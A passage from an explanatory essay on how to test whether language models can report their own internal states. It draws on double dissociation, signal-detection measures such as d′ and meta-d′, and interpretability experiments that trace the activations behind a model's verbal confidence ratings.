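If the model can report the topic but not the tone, tone might be harder to report in some way that the matching did not control for. In Rubin and colleagues' test, changing only the injection layer made the same question much harder.

Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. If a patient can recognise faces but not words, words may just be harder. If another patient has the opposite pattern, that explanation no longer works. For a state that a model never reports, the opposite pattern has to come from a different task, one that uses the state without asking about it. Here are some invented scores, again with 0.50 as chance:

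| | Reporting the state | Using it in an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tone | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If tone were only a weaker signal, it should do worse in both columns. It does better in one, so the problem must be specific to reporting. The report might still fail for a mundane reason, such as a confusing question about tone, which is why the check on naming matters.

The experiment in which Claude kept breaking lines at the right column, with no number in its J-space, partly fits this pattern, but the model could state the length when asked. Ferrara's results come closer. The pain vector strongly affected what the models chose to do but did not make its own label more likely, whereas the ocean and joy vectors did in Qwen2.5-7B. To complete the pattern, an experiment would have to show that an equally strong ocean vector affects those choices less.

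*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes related dissociations in people, whose performance can use information that their self-evaluation lacks, and vice versa. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can do well at a visual task but can't tell on which trials they did well. In simple laboratory tasks, people sometimes press the wrong button and realise it almost at once, so they have information about the right answer that didn't control the response.

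### Measuring self-knowledge separately from performance

Psychologists have worked on a similar measurement problem for decades. In signal detection theory, a person's ability to tell two kinds of trial apart is d′, the distance between the average internal signals on the two kinds of trial, in standard deviations. It is separate from the threshold for saying "yes". With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

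```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
```

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. The 1.8 standard deviations calculated earlier for Gemma is a d′.

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish three properties of confidence ratings. Bias is how confident someone tends to be overall. Sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes. Efficiency is their sensitivity relative to how well they do the task. A shy person who rates every answer "not sure" might have excellent insight that the ratings don't show.

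Sensitivity depends heavily on how difficult the task is. Suppose an ideal observer chooses between two equally likely options and bases both the choice and the confidence on the same signal. In the standard model, with d′ = 1, the observer is right 69 per cent of the time, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66. With d′ = 2, those figures rise to 84 per cent and 0.80. The observer's insight is perfect in both cases, even though the AUROC is much higher on the easier task. An observer who is purely guessing can't have any sensitivity, because the right answers are right only by chance.

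Fleming and Lau therefore recommend meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives their efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the evidence available for the decision is lost by the time the person rates their confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models, where one may seem to have better insight than another only because it is better at the task.

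A similar correction would help with the four variables. Suppose a probe reads the topic with a d′ of 3 and tone with a d′ of 1, and the model's reports have a d′ of 0.9 and 0.3. Both reports have 30 per cent of the probe's d′, as uniform weak access would predict, even though their AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.58 look like selective access. The probe is only a rough benchmark, since it is trained on labelled examples and may use information that the rest of the network can't. The choice of benchmark doesn't matter when a report's d′ is zero, because the ratio is then zero too.

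### Where a judgement of confidence comes from

These measures show how good a self-assessment is, but not what produces it. Fleming and Daw compare three models of how a person decides whether dots are moving left or right and then reports their confidence.

In the first-order model, the decision and the confidence use the same internal signal. If the signal points slightly to the right, the person says "right" with low confidence. Confidence cannot drop below 50 per cent, because a signal that favoured "left" would have made the person say "left". In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice, so the person can change their mind. In the second-order model, confidence is the person's estimate of how reliable the decision was, inferred from the choice itself and a separate signal related to the one used for the decision.

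The fact that people can realise they have made a mistake therefore counts against the simple first-order model, but it doesn't favour the second-order model over the postdecisional one. Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice should itself change a person's confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and others in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Their confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better when given after the decision than before it. The later ratings may also have benefited from extra thinking time, so the result isn't decisive.

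Researchers can easily mistake first-order processing for metacognition. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, people's sense of having caused an event depended on both the delay before it and the amount of sensory noise. A first-order model could predict this pattern, even though it looks like people are taking their own uncertainty into account.

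Fleming and Daw use "second-order" in a narrower sense than it has in the debate about introspection. They describe their second-order observer as judging its own decision with the same calculation it would use to judge someone else's. A language model could do this too, without any privileged access.

### Cutting the path from state to report

With a language model, researchers can also look for the parts of the network that connect a state to the report. If they disable only that connection, the model should lose the ability to report the state but still use it for other things. In the four-variable example, the model would still write about the ocean but could no longer say which topic had been active in its processing. It should still be able to report the planned word if that report depends on a different connection.

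In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) show how researchers might find such a path. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was. The two positions that mattered were the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the confidence rating.

- **Steering** at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, it worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.
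- **Restoring** one activation tested whether it was sufficient. The researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, and confidence fell to the lowest category. Putting back the original activation at the line break recovered part of the confidence, and doing so at the colon recovered nearly all of it.
- **Averaging out** the activation at either position partly disrupted the rating.
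- **Swapping** in the line-break activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating on a high-confidence trial, although the question and answer stayed the same.

They also blocked attention between positions. The results suggest that the model collects information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it later at the colon. At the line break, the model has not yet read the request for a rating, so the request can't have created that state. Martorell and Bianchi's worry about questions therefore doesn't apply to it.

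The activation at the line break also predicted the stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens alone did. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer, in line with second-order accounts. The finding rules out a simple readout of those probabilities. But a postdecisional process would also draw on more evidence than the choice did, so the finding fits both postdecisional and second-order accounts.

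This is incomplete as a cutting test because the answer was already in the prompt, where interfering with the line break could not have damaged it. A better first-order task, such as deciding whether to look the answer up, would use the same uncertainty later on. If the model still looked up the right questions after the cut but its ratings no longer varied with its uncertainty, the cut would have stopped the model from reporting its uncertainty but not from using it.

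Disabling one mechanism may have only a partial effect because, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, several overlapping mechanisms may produce the rating. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* mentions a related problem, the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing component. A report that persists after researchers disable a path may therefore still depend on that path in the intact model.

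Zou and colleagues came closer to blocking reports about injected concepts without removing the information those reports need. Resetting the gate heads usually stopped the models from reporting an injection's position, even when the researchers supplied the router heads with outputs from an injected run, so that the position was still available at that stage. The next step would be to test whether models with reset gate heads can still do a task that depends on the injected concept, such as completing a sentence that could be about either of two things.

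Among the models Atkinson and colleagues studied, those that reported their preferences accurately depended most on layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. The inaccurate ones also depended most on layer 38 for reporting, but they depended most on layer 49 for choosing. If an accurate model uses the same components for both, disabling them would ruin the choice as well as the report. Researchers would therefore have to disable components after the point where the paths for choosing and reporting separate.

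If all of this works, and the report fails while everything else still works, the model has a separate mechanism that carries information about one of its states into its answers. Singh and colleagues regard this separability as a testable sign of second-order representation, but not as part of its definition. The mechanism might be a simple relay, which they compare to the metal strip in a thermostat that bends with the temperature. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it to stand in for the temperature.

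Asking the model where the state came from would not settle this either. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor could represent what a state contains without representing whether a prompt or an injection caused it, while a simple detector might learn to recognise the signature of an injection. It would be stronger evidence if cutting the path also stopped the model from double-checking its work when its processing had gone wrong.
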